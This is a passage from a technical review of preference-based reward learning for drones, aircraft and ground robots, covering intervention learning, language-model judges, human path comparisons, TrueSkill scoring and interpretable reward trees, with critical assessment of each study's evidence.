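$\rho_t$ is the same ratio of probabilities as in PPO, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one in that state. The term in front is 1 when this distance is at most $\eta$ and 0 otherwise, so a state stops affecting the update once the policy has changed too much there. Wang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.05 and $\lambda$ to 1.5, and gave this loss the same weight as the direct one.

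The reward model has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Comparisons of equal-length clips leave the reward undetermined only by a single constant added at every step. But each override compares two actions in the same state, so overrides leave a separate constant undetermined for every state. This matters because the policy update adds up rewards from different states.

In practice, the levels probably come from pretraining. SPAR-H starts with a pretrained reward model meant to approximate the simulator's reward, which is one point for each new stretch of river. The method therefore adapts an existing policy and reward, and still depends on a hand-written reward.

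### Five rollouts and a flight down the Wabash

For the simulated test, a person supervised five flights by the same partly trained policy and overrode 144 of its 846 actions (17%). The share overridden ranged from 5% in the longest flight to 53% in the shortest. Wang and colleagues then trained every method on these flights, adding one flight at a time.

| Method | What it learns from an override |
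|---|---|
| IWR | Imitates all the actions flown, with extra weight on the human's |
| HG-DAgger | Imitates only the human's actions |
| COACH | Scores the agent's rejected action −1, and each accepted action 0.1 |
| SPAR-P | Uses the direct loss alone |
| SPAR-R | Uses the reward model alone |
| SPAR-D | Uses DPO, with an earlier policy as the reference |

After all five flights, SPAR-H had the highest average reward and varied least between starting positions. SPAR-P came second. SPAR-R barely improved on the original policy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its cautious updates, though the undetermined reward levels could also have contributed. SPAR-D did poorly too. IWR improved on the original policy at all five stages of training, but by less than SPAR-H at three of them.

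SPAR-P did better than the imitation methods, which suggests that knowing which action the human rejected helps. But the evidence is limited. The final test used the same five starting positions as the training flights, so it reveals little about performance on new stretches of river, and five results per method are too few to rank methods with similar scores. The results also come from one small set of overrides, and a different overseer might have intervened at other moments.

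The researchers then flew a real drone along about 1.7 km of the Wabash River in Indiana. It took 377 steps over five flights, each limited by its battery. Each forward step was 10 metres, and SPAR-H retrained the policy every 10 steps if there had been overrides. The overseer intervened in about 23% of steps, most often late in the first two flights, when the segmentation network segmented the water beyond a bridge incorrectly and the drone kept turning on the spot. Later flights needed fewer overrides. On the fifth, the drone passed a highway bridge without an override, although the water mask had the same fault as on the first flight.

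This shows that a policy can learn from overrides during a real flight. It doesn't show how much SPAR-H contributed, because neither another method nor a fixed policy was tested on the river. Some of the decline in overrides could have come from easier stretches of water or a more tolerant overseer.

Overrides have one clear safety advantage over comparing clips because the person can act before the crash. But the method learns only from dangers the overseer notices in time. When a simulated flight ended in a violation the overseer had missed, Wang and colleagues left its final step out of the training data.

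### A language model that scores whole flights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Precise Intent-Aligned VLA Aerial Navigation via Expert-Guided GRPO*, trained a drone to follow instructions about how to fly, such as passing left of one object and right of the next. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into flight commands. A language model scores each complete simulated flight on how well it followed the instruction. Training uses these ratings relative to one another, since each flight's advantage is its score minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

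If every flight in a group fails equally badly, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore add one flight from a rule-based expert to each group. With three failed flights that each score 1 and an expert flight that scores 9, the advantages are −0.58 for each failure and 1.73 for the expert.

| Policy | Success on easy tasks | Success on difficult tasks |
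|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 33.5% | 18.7% |
| With scored flights | – | 26.4% |
| With scored flights and an expert flight in each group | 68.2% | 43.1% |

On difficult tasks, much of the improvement came from the expert demonstration flights, which contributed more than the scores alone.

Certified drone pilots checked the language model's scores on 10,000 flights. Chen and colleagues counted a score as agreeing with the pilots if it fell within a set tolerance of their average score. They describe the agreement as high but don't report the rate or the tolerance. Almost any scorer would agree with the pilots if the tolerance were wide enough.

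The reported "intent alignment" score also rose from 4.50 to 7.24. The same language model produced this score and the training reward, so the score would rise even if the policy had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The success rates are better evidence. Having pilots compare flights from before and after training, without knowing which were which, would be better still. If the pilots had judged the 10,000 flights in pairs, they would have produced 5,000 comparisons, five times as many as in the Zurich study. The trained policy also followed several instructions on a real drone without further training, but the paper reports no success rate for those flights.

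### People comparing paths for ground robots

Some preference studies on ground robots do not have people compare trajectories. In *EnQuery* (2024), a script answered the comparisons by always choosing the trajectory that kept further from people. *HALO* (2025) fitted a camera-based reward to ranked actions and yes-or-no answers.

Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of human evidence in *CHOP*. They took 187,920 camera images from robots that people had driven by remote control, and drew four possible paths on each. One was the path the robot had taken, two were rotated copies, and the fourth went towards the side that an annotator favoured. Annotators compared the paths in pairs and chose the safer or more appropriate one. The six pairs per image make 1.13 million comparisons. Two of the eight annotators judged each image, and they agreed 79% of the time. If both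 judged every pair separately at four seconds each, the work would have taken about 2,500 hours.

Seneviratne and colleagues adapted three existing navigation policies using two methods. One trains the policy to imitate whichever path won the most comparisons. The other fits a Bradley-Terry reward model and trains the policy on it, with a penalty for deviating far from the original policy. They tested both methods on a four-legged robot among pedestrians, pillars and desks. The robot had only its camera and no separate system to avoid obstacles.

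| Training | Successful runs, out of 45 | Collisions or interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the recorded path | 9 | 0.96 |
| Imitates the preferred path | 22 | 0.53 |
| Reward model | 25 | 0.21 |

The comparisons clearly helped, since 22 successes against 9 is unlikely to be luck. The evidence that the reward model did better than imitation is weaker, because three extra successes could easily be chance and the whole drop in collisions came from one of the three policies.

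An annotator can see that a path drawn on an image leads into a pillar before the robot gets there, which is an advantage over a short clip. But the image doesn't show movement, so the annotator has to guess where a pedestrian will go. Drawn paths would also be harder to use for a drone, because a line on a flat image doesn't show clearly whether the path goes over a branch, under it or into it.

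### Adding reasons to the comparisons

Annotators could also explain why they prefer one path to another. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated off-road ground robot that moves in two dimensions, not a drone. The annotator compared 350 pairs of clips, with the same start, goal and obstacles within each pair, and tagged the better clip with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags. Its output, weighted by 0.1 or 0.2, then supplemented a hand-written reward that already penalised collisions.

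Nayak and colleagues also tried a smoothing penalty on large rewards and on abrupt changes from one step to the next. Three people then compared trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them. Each cell gives the results for weights of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Reward model learns from | Reached the goal safely | Chosen in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 67%, 65% | 33%, 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73%, 68% | 65%, 67% |
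| Choices, with smoothing | 75%, 82% | 68%, 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing | 78%, 73% | 67%, 80% |

Reasons made a large difference to the blind comparisons without smoothing. With smoothing, they added nothing to those comparisons and had mixed effects on success. Smoothing takes none of the annotator's time, so it seems sensible to try it first. Reasons might still be useful for a drone if they show that annotators are rejecting flights because of something missing from the reward model's inputs, such as noise.

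### Tuning a few parameters

In a more modest use of comparisons, people judge only how the robot should behave, and it learns to avoid obstacles through ordinary training. Dance and Choi (2020) describe how Naver Labs did this for a robot that delivers drinks in a café. The team first trained one policy in simulation that takes seven adjustable parameters as input. Four limit the robot's speed and acceleration. The other three set how close in time it may come to a collision, the penalty for coming closer than that, and the penalty for an emergency stop.

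Five people then made 20 comparisons each. A Bayesian neural network, which estimates its own uncertainty, helped choose the pairs and find the best setting. Nobody had to wait for the policy to retrain between questions. If each parameter had ten levels, there would be ten million settings. Finding the best one would take at least 24 answers, or 84 if 20% of them were wrong, so 100 comparisons could plausibly be enough.

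The participants preferred the chosen setting in 28 of 30 pairs of videos. They were the same five people who had supplied the comparisons, and the competing videos used settings drawn at random from a range an expert considered reasonable. This is good evidence that the method found what these people liked, but not that it beats careful tuning by an expert on the real robot. A drone team could use the method to set cruising speed or distance from walls, while keeping limits that no preference can override.

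In *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences*, Keselman, Shih and colleagues (2023) tuned 12 parameters of a simulated robot that moves through crowds. Their method, SortCMA, is an evolutionary search in which a person ranks each round's trajectories by comparing them in pairs. For each of four scenes, the person had a goal chosen in advance, such as waiting to cross and passing behind people. When two trajectories looked the same, the person could let a hand-written score decide, and did so almost half the time in later rounds.

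An online survey then compared SortCMA's settings with the default settings, settings tuned on the hand-written score, and settings from an earlier preference method. The analysis covers 113 people who watched every video to the end. When they rated the robots one at a time, with collisions marked in the video, SortCMA came first or close to first in all four scenes. When they then ranked all four robots from a single video without collision marks, SortCMA won clearly in only one scene and tied for first in another. In the other two scenes, 69% and 81% of people ranked the default settings above it.

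The two tests also differed in other ways, since following four robots at once is harder than rating one. But people apparently overlooked collisions that would have changed their minds, even when watching from directly above. A drone clipping a branch in a two-second video would be at least as easy to miss. A simulator detects every contact, so it can mark each one in the clips.

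## Comparisons in drone filming, air traffic models and jet handling

Four older aviation studies dealt with tasks where good flying is easier to recognise than to define with a formula. Two were about filming, one about how air taxis land and one about handling fast jets. Only one, a filming study, used people's comparisons to decide how a real aircraft flew. The other three used people's ratings or answers generated by a script.

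### Star ratings for a filming drone

Gschwindt, Camci and colleagues (2019), in *Can a Robot Become a Movie Director?*, trained a network to choose the side from which a drone films a walking person. Every six seconds the network picked left, right, front or back, and a conventional planner then found a path that avoided obstacles. Its inputs were a height map of the surroundings, the current viewpoint and how long the drone had held that viewpoint.

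The researchers trained one version on a hand-written reward that scored the camera angle and the person's size in the picture, favoured changing viewpoint every 12 seconds and penalised crashes. For the other version, people in the lab gave each six-second stretch of footage one to five stars, or zero for a collision. The program converted the stars directly into rewards, without a reward model, so every training step needed a new rating. Training took 1,500 ratings (about 2.5 hours of footage) in a simple simulated world of blocks and 2,500 (about 4 hours) in a realistic neighbourhood.

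The ratings had the shifting-scale problem described in the first section. The reward dipped at several points during training, which the researchers attributed to raters having different standards.

Ten viewers then ranked 30-second clips from four policies in each of five new scenes. A score of 10 means everyone ranked the policy first, and a score of 0 means everyone ranked it last.

| How the drone chose its viewpoint | Average score | Range across scenes |
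|---|---|---|
| Trained on the hand-written reward | 8.2 | 5.3–10.0 |
| Trained on people's ratings | 7.1 | 5.0–9.0 |
| Always behind the person | 3.8 | 2.0–4.7 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0.3–1.3 |

One place in the ranking equals 3.3 points, so the hand-written reward ranked a third of a place higher on average. The version trained on ratings scored clearly higher in one scene and tied in another. These results show that a drone can learn to film reasonably well from ratings, but ten viewers and one training run of each kind per environment are too few to show which approach is better.

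The researchers also flew a real drone around a heap of rubble, using a policy trained on the hand-written reward. They didn't fly the policy trained on people's ratings.

### "Which video is more calm?"

Bonatti, one of that team, then used comparisons in *Batteries, camera, action!* (Bonatti, Bucker and colleagues, 2020). Its goal was to let people ask a drone for a calm or exciting shot without setting its path by hand. The paper described a shot with six numbers, including the drone's distance from the actor, its tilt angle and how fast it circles.

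The researchers first measured how much a camera parameter must change before people notice. More than 200 online participants watched pairs of clips and said whether the camera perspective was the same or different. They could detect a change in circling speed of only 2.5 degrees per second, but a change in tilt had to reach 5 or 10 degrees, depending on the type of shot. The researchers built their later clips from steps of this size, which helps to avoid pairs that look identical.

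In the next survey, 200 people compared pairs of 15-second clips on 15 qualities, such as which was calmer. Many of the qualities were correlated, so the researchers reduced them to seven, including "calm", "exciting" and "revealing". Another 500 people then compared 200 new clips on those seven. If they judged 12 pairs each, as in the earlier surveys, every clip appeared in about 60 pairs.

### From comparisons to scores with TrueSkill

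The researchers turned these answers into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for players of online games. For each quality, it gives every clip a Gaussian distribution, whose mean $\mu$ is the estimated score and whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is the uncertainty. If people find clip 1 calmer than clip 2, the means become

$$\mu_1+\frac{\sigma_1^2}{c}\,v \quad\text{and}\quad \mu_2-\frac{\sigma_2^2}{c}\,v, \qquad c^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\beta^2,$$

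where $\beta$ allows for inconsistent answers and $v$ is larger for more surprising ones. Both standard deviations shrink.

With TrueSkill's usual settings, every clip starts with a score of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. After one comparison, the winner's score is 29.2 and the loser's is 20.8. If the two clips are compared again, each score moves by 1.8 if the same clip wins and by 5.7 if the other one does.

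TrueSkill can only score clips that people have compared. To produce new shots, Bonatti and colleagues fitted a model that takes the seven desired scores and predicts the numbers that define a shot.

### Why a poor fit still gave usable shots

The fit was poor. A linear model had an $R^2$ of 0.19 and a neural network had 0.22, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Doing the reverse, predicting viewers' scores from the camera path, gave an $R^2$ of 0.69.

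The researchers explain the difference by noting that each path has one set of scores, but many paths can have the same scores. Suppose circling the actor at 20 degrees per second is equally exciting in either direction. A model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict a velocity halfway between the two, which is zero, so the drone won't circle at all. They expect a neural network to do better with more data, but more data wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

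A user who asks for a calm shot presumably doesn't mind which calm path the drone takes, so a better test is whether viewers see the requested quality. The researchers made 42 simulated clips and 28 with a real Parrot Bebop 2 drone, varying how much of each quality they requested. Fifteen people rated each clip from 1 to 5. Average ratings rose with the amount requested, even in a simulated football scene unlike the one used to fit the model.

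This is good evidence that comparisons from ordinary viewers can guide a real drone. It doesn't show that the fitted model was necessary, because the researchers didn't test simpler options, such as reusing the settings of the calmest clip among the original 200.

### Filming with a vision-language model as the judge

More recent work replaces the viewers with a vision-language model. In *Agentic Aerial Cinematography*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) first ask the model to choose viewpoints for a requested indoor video, then refine each one by comparisons. The program proposes a new camera position and heading near the current ones and renders both views. The vision-language model, GPT-6 Astra in the current version, picks the view that better matches a written description. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices guides the next proposal, and the search stops after 100 comparisons per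 viewpoint.

In one test, seven searches started within a metre of a target view, and all ended with images that an image-recognition network rated as almost identical to the target, although GPT-6 Astra was given only a description of it. The researchers also flew a planned path with a real quadrotor in a motion-capture arena. The filmed scene was still simulated, so the flight tested path-following rather than filming.

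In *VERTIGO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) generate several virtual camera paths for each written request and have a vision-language model describe the rendered results. A program ranks the paths by how closely each description matches the request, then trains the generator on the resulting pairs with DPO. This cut the rate of off-screen characters from 38% to nearly zero. The researchers had also tried asking the model for scores from 0 to 9, but these were too close together to separate good paths from bad ones.

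### A model of how air taxis land

Engineers test an aircraft's collision-avoidance system in millions of simulated near misses before it goes into service. These simulations need an encounter model, which generates realistic flight paths for the aircraft involved. The model for manned aircraft came from nine months of US radar data with almost 400,000 encounters. No such data existed for air taxis, so *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) proposed asking an expert which simulated landings look more realistic.

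An encounter model has to be realistic across many situations, so each question shows two sets of landings instead of two single ones. Both sets start from the same positions, but each comes from a different policy. The reward behind each policy has five parts. Two are fixed, a large bonus for landing and a small penalty for flying backwards. The expert's answers determine the weights of the other three:

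$$r = \text{fixed parts} - w_1\,(\text{jerk}) - w_2\,\frac{\text{speed}}{\text{height}} - w_3\,(\text{acceleration}).$$

Jerk is the change in acceleration from one step to the next. The middle term applies only below 50 feet, where the penalty for a given speed is ten times as large at 4 feet as at 40. The weights add up to 1, so only two of them need to be learned. The fixed landing bonus ensures that every landing in a question reaches the ground, so none of the expert's answers are needed to teach the aircraft to land.

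### Two ways of choosing the questions

Both of the methods that Katz and colleagues tested start from a random sample of weight settings that fit the answers so far. The first picks the two settings, $w_i$ and $w_j$, that maximise

$$p(w_i)\,p(w_j)+\mu\,\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert,$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of a setting. It therefore prefers pairs that are plausible but different, and $\mu$ controls how much the difference counts.

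The second method, probabilistic Q-Eval, draws a line halfway between two settings. The expert's answer suggests which side of the line the true weights are on, so the method picks a pair whose line passes near the middle of the sample and splits it as evenly as possible.

In the tests, a program with hidden weights answered the questions instead of the expert suggested by the paper's title. Both methods came close to those weights after about 40 questions. The first method was faster, but only once the researchers had set $\mu$ high enough. With a low value, it chose pairs that were too similar. The researchers tuned $\mu$ by checking the results against the hidden weights, which would be impossible with a real expert.

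Learning was hardly affected when 10% of the answers were wrong. With 20% wrong, it was slower but still came close after about 40 questions, and with 30% wrong it failed. This roughly matches the one-bit limit. Forty answers carry at most 11 bits at a 20% error rate, but at 30% they carry fewer than 5, enough to distinguish only about 27 settings.

Katz and colleagues estimate that an expert would take about 15 minutes to answer 40 questions. This seems optimistic, because generating the questions could take up to ten of those minutes, leaving the expert around eight seconds per question to compare two sets of landings. The finished model also adds randomness to the landings, because a safety test needs variety. The expert would not have judged that randomness, since the landings in the questions come from policies without it.

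According to Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation*, a public collection now includes an urban air mobility model developed with Stanford University, where Katz worked. That model is probably a version of this one.

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) later tested a related method on people in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*. They asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each about a simulated car. They started with four hand-written reward terms, such as staying in lane, and added a fifth that a small neural network learned from each person's answers. The fifth term improved predictions of new answers by 2% to 21% for everyone except the driver whose answers the first four already predicted best.

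### Growing a reward tree from comparisons

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a reward tree, a compromise between a weighted sum and a neural network. A weighted sum is easy to read but can't express a rule such as "never go below this altitude, but otherwise ignore altitude", while a neural network can express the rule but is hard to read. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each moment of a flight, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The results lead to a leaf, which has a fixed reward.

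The program builds the tree from comparisons in four stages:

1. It gives each flight a score by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons, without looking at what happened during the flight.
2. It divides each flight's score equally among its steps. A leaf's reward is the average of these values over all the steps that fall into it.
3. Starting with a single leaf, it repeatedly adds the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted.
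4. It then removes questions that contribute too little, with a small penalty for every remaining leaf.

Suppose three jets, A, B and C, each fly for 20 seconds, with one step per second, and an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. With a single leaf, every step has the same reward, so the tree cannot predict any of these preferences. The table shows what happens after the program adds the question about altitude.

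| Flight | Score from comparisons | Seconds below 50 | Return, one leaf | Return, two leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | −30 | −25.6 |
| B | −20 | 2 | −30 | −28.2 |
| C | −60 | 8 | −30 | −36.2 |

The reward is now −2.6 per second below 50 and −1.28 above it, and the tree predicts all three answers correctly. The method is crude because it attributes flight C's low score partly to the 12 seconds the flight spent at a safe altitude. Bewley and colleagues found that it worked better than several more complex alternatives.

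### Trees against neural networks

They tested the trees on three simulated tasks: joining another jet's straight path, chasing a jet that flies erratically, and approaching a runway. In each run, the agent flew 200 times, and an error-free script made 1,000 comparisons between new flights and randomly chosen earlier ones. The table shows the agent's median shortfall over ten runs, where 0 means it did as well as with the true reward and 1 means it did no better than random flying.

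| Reward model | Follow | Chase | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0.014 |
| Tree that minimises wrong predictions | 0.120 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Tree with the earlier splitting rule | 0.284 | 0.126 | 0.062 |

The better tree performed almost as well as the neural network on two tasks and noticeably worse on following, the simplest task. On following and landing, it predicted the annotator's choices more accurately than the network, yet the agent trained with it flew worse. Tien and colleagues' robot-arm experiments also showed that a reward model's accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs.

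Both kinds of model still worked fairly well with 250 comparisons, or with up to about 20% wrong answers. In all of these results, scripts gave the answers, including the wrong ones. The script's true reward also used only features from the list of 30 available to the tree, so the tree always had the features it needed. Real pilots may care about something that isn't on the list. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier report of this work, not independent support for it.

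### More parameters, more answers

Across these studies, the number of answers grew with how much they had to determine:

| Study | What the answers determined | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues (2019) | Three weights that add up to 1 | about 40 | Script |
| Lin and colleagues | Position and heading of one camera view | 100 | Vision-language model |
| Katz and colleagues (2021) | Four weights and one learned term | 100 per person | 15 people |
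| Bewley and colleagues | A tree with about 20 leaves | 1,000 | Script |
| Gschwindt and colleagues | A network that picks one of four viewpoints | 1,500 and 2,500 ratings | People in the lab |

These are the numbers that the researchers chose to collect, not the minimum needed, and a rating isn't equivalent to a comparison. The pattern still fits the earlier calculations of how many answers it takes to learn a reward. The numbers are small partly because somebody had already written the landing bonus, built the planner that avoids walls or chosen the 30 features.

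### Reading a reward before flight

Engineers can inspect a reward tree before an aircraft flies using it. Bewley and colleagues inspected their best chase-task tree, which had 17 leaves. It contained the correct rule about staying above an altitude of 50, and the agent broke that rule in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree did not capture the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, as its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf's reward was also based on a single second of one flight and appears to be wrong.

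They could also trace a reward back to the answers that produced it. The low-altitude leaf was based on 30 seconds from four flights. The script had preferred the safe flight in all 49 comparisons between a flight that went too low and one that stayed in the neighbouring safe region. An engineer could use this information to decide which rules need more comparisons.

The evidence from people comes from Bewley and Lecue (2021), who introduced reward trees in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. They asked 62 people for about 600 comparisons on each of four simple simulated tasks. The agents learned to land a spacecraft and balance a pendulum, but failed at a maze and at driving a car to a target.

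The car's tree showed why. It penalised leaving a narrow strip straight ahead of the starting position and sometimes rewarded facing away from the target. The target was ahead of the car in most of the successful recordings, so driving straight was associated with success. Tien and colleagues found the same reward misidentification with robot arms, but here it was visible in the tree.

In another test, one person answered comparisons while the spacecraft was learning to land. When all the answers came early in training, the final tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft crashed. When Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of answers over a longer period, the tree penalised fast descents and the landings became softer. There was only one run of each kind, but the results are evidence from a person's answers for continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changes.

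Readable rewards are harder to build when the input is a camera image, because an engineer cannot interpret a rule about one pixel. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) explores trees that can learn from images without hand-made features. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues predict the reward for language models from concepts that people can understand.

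It is also unclear how many faults a reader would catch in advance. Bewley and Lecue explained the car's tree after seeing the car fail, and the jet researchers already knew the true reward when they examined their tree. A fairer test would give engineers several trees, some faulty, before any policy had been trained on them, and ask which were safe to use.
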